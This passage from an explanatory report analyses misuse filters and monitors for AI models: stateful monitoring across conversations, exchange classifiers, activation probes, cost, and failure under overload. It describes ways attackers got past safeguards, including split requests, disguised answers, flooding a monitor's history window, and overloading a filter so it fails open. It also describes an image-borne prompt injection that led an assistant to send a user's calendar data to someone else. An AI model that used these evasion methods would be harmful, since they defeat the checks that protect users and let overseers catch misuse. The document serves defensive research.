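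If the pieces arrive in separate conversations, the filter needs more history than the model has, and the operator has to know which conversations come from the same person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore judges a defence by whether it identifies a harmful user before they complete the task.

The simplest method in that study checks a window of the user's most recent requests. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the earlier pieces out of the window, much as a flood of connections could make a 1998 detector drop its older records. The researchers also tested a filter that stores up to 30 of the most suspicious requests of any age from a user's history. This improved detection among as many as 400 requests, but an attacker who adapted to it could still greatly increase the false-positive rate.

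*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) measures the benefit of linking conversations to detect cyberattacks spread over many of them. With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, a monitor that linked conversations caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% and flagged 2.7%.

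The advantage was larger with 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. The monitor with a history caught 85% of attacks and flagged 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor would have had to flag 9% to catch as many attacks. The monitor with a history still raised about four false alarms for every attack conversation, and real traffic contains far fewer attacks. The researchers conclude that their monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

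Giving a monitor a history can also make it flag too much. A different Chen et al. (2025) found that monitors with a memory did better than those without one on harmful tasks broken into smaller requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found the same pattern, although it took its harmful requests from the same collection. It also tested conversations in which the answering model refused at the point where harm would have begun. A monitor that read the conversation step by step flagged 82% to 99% of them when run with nine of the models tested. It seems to have responded mostly to the subject of the conversation and little to the refusal.

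Nearly all this evidence comes from text, and a history of images is harder to keep. Pictures take more storage and processing than most messages, and storing them raises privacy concerns. An operator could instead keep a short description of each picture, but a description written before the other pictures arrive may leave out a detail that matters later. For example, a picture described as "a bedroom" may also show a small camera on the shelf.

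### Checking the answer

The model's answer may put into words what the images showed only in combination. If the model copies out the words on the four cards, even a text-only filter can check the whole insult. A caption could also state the comparison between the football team and the snails that the two photographs only suggested.

But some answers make sense only alongside the request, and attackers have exploited this. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used separate classifiers for requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past that earlier system. Some scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long, harmless text and had the model put them together, so the request was literally split within a single message. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could understand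 it without the request.

Such tricks can make the answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that harm the answers less.

They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then checks the request and answer together as the model writes. They had expected this to help against split requests, because the model often begins its answer by recognisably putting the parts together.

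Invited testers tried to find attacks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier.

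The rate fell by about half, but this could be chance, because testers found two attacks where the earlier rate would have produced about four in the same number of attempts. Two later systems that also used exchange classifiers provide more evidence. Across all three systems, testers found eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. The later systems included other improvements too, so the exchange classifier may not account for the whole drop.

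All these tests used text. An exchange classifier for images would have to receive the same images as the model, or it could lack the context to understand the answer.

Screening the answer also fails if the answer leaves out the harm, as most of the video descriptions did. A moderation service that checked only a model's descriptions of the videos would have passed most of that footage.

Many applications display an answer while the model is still writing it, but OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the answer is complete. An application that needs to block harmful text must hold the answer back until then, or use a filter that checks the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject, so blocking every flagged answer would hide some safe ones.

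When a model can act as well as write, the harm may happen before anyone reads an answer. In one Trail of Bits demonstration, text hidden in an image led Google's command-line assistant to send a user's calendar data to someone else, because the user's settings approved such actions automatically. To prevent this, a filter would have had to check the action before it ran. Trail of Bits considers it a stronger defence to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

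### The cost of checking everything

Suppose each of n images takes T tokens. The filter processes nT image tokens whether it checks the images separately or together. Checking them together takes more compute because attention also relates tokens across images, which makes about n times as many pairs. Attention is only part of a model's computation, so total compute usually rises by much less than a factor of n.

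A growing conversation can cost far more. If a user adds one image per message and the filter rereads the whole history each time, it reads

T(1 + 2 + … + n) = Tn(n + 1)/2

image tokens in all. For 20 images, this is the equivalent of 210. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 1,296 tokens in Claude, so at Claude Haiku 4.5's price of $1 per million tokens, reading 20 such pictures once costs about 2.6 cents. Rereading the history after every message costs about 27 cents. A filter can avoid most of the extra work by storing its calculations for the earlier messages. Cunningham and colleagues use this method to check an answer repeatedly while the model writes it.

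Another way to save money is to run a cheap filter on everything and send only suspicious requests to a better one. If the cheap filter costs c₁ per request, the better one costs c₂, and the cheap one passes on a share e of requests, the average cost is

C = c₁ + ec₂.

In the first staged system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, more accurate one, and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. On average, the system therefore used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. Because the second classifier decided whether to block, the first could raise many false alarms without causing many refusals.

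Their final system replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the answering model's own activations. At each token, the probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers set by training, and σ converts the result to a probability of harm. For a model of 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which reduced the average cost to roughly 0.055c₂.

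| System | Cost relative to the earlier system | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system refused one real request in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. MiShield flagged about one safe image set in ten, but the two rates are not comparable because MiShield's sets were chosen to test for false alarms and it covers many more kinds of harm.

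Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the last system and found no single attack that drew answers to all eight questions with half the usual detail. Public testers also found no such attack on the two-stage system without a probe, but experts working separately did, with much effort and automated tools.

A staged system for images needs a first stage that checks the whole request. If the first filter, which uses less compute, checks images one at a time, it passes the four cards of the insult. A stronger second filter that checks images together would not catch such requests, because it would never receive them.

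A probe could solve this problem because it uses what the answering model has already computed from all the images and text. It also avoids differences in resizing, transparency or frame selection because it doesn't process a separate copy of the input. In this respect, it is like an intrusion detector running on the receiving computer.

Cunningham and colleagues' training method also suits requests that become harmful gradually. They labelled only complete exchanges, but gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. The probe could therefore give a harmless opening a low score and raise it later if the exchange became harmful. It made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so combining their scores caught more attacks than either method alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, and these text tests don't show how well it would detect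 harm spread across images. If the model doesn't connect the images, its activations may contain little for a probe to detect.

### When the filter is overloaded

Even an accurate filter can receive more requests than it can check. AWS limits its image filter to 25 images a second by default, and customers cannot change this. A request with 600 images, split into 30 calls of 20, would use 24 seconds of that capacity. Oracle's default limit is about 200,000 image tokens a minute. AWS limits another of its guardrail services to 1,500 calls a minute, and its *Quotas* warns that some calls may be rejected during a sudden burst even when the total is below that limit.

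The operator has to decide whether the filter fails open or closed. If it fails open, unchecked requests get through, which gives an attacker a reason to overload it. If it fails closed, it blocks those requests, so an attacker can shut out other users by overloading it.

Developers can also allow unchecked requests by accident. If OpenAI's moderation step fails, the developer receives an error instead of the scores, but the model still writes its answer. An application that doesn't look for the error may display an answer that no filter has checked.

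An application, unlike a passive detector, can hold a request until the filter is free. Limits on each account can keep one user from taking all the capacity. The application could also temporarily accept fewer images per request, which would reduce the load without refusing all requests.

If the second stage of Anthropic's staged system became unavailable, the operator could also rely on the probe temporarily, with a stricter threshold for blocking. That might be better than blocking everything the probe marked as suspicious, which would stop about 5.5% of traffic instead of the usual 0.05%, or allowing all of it, which would let through the requests that most needed a second check. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe alone did almost as well as the separate classifier when the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.
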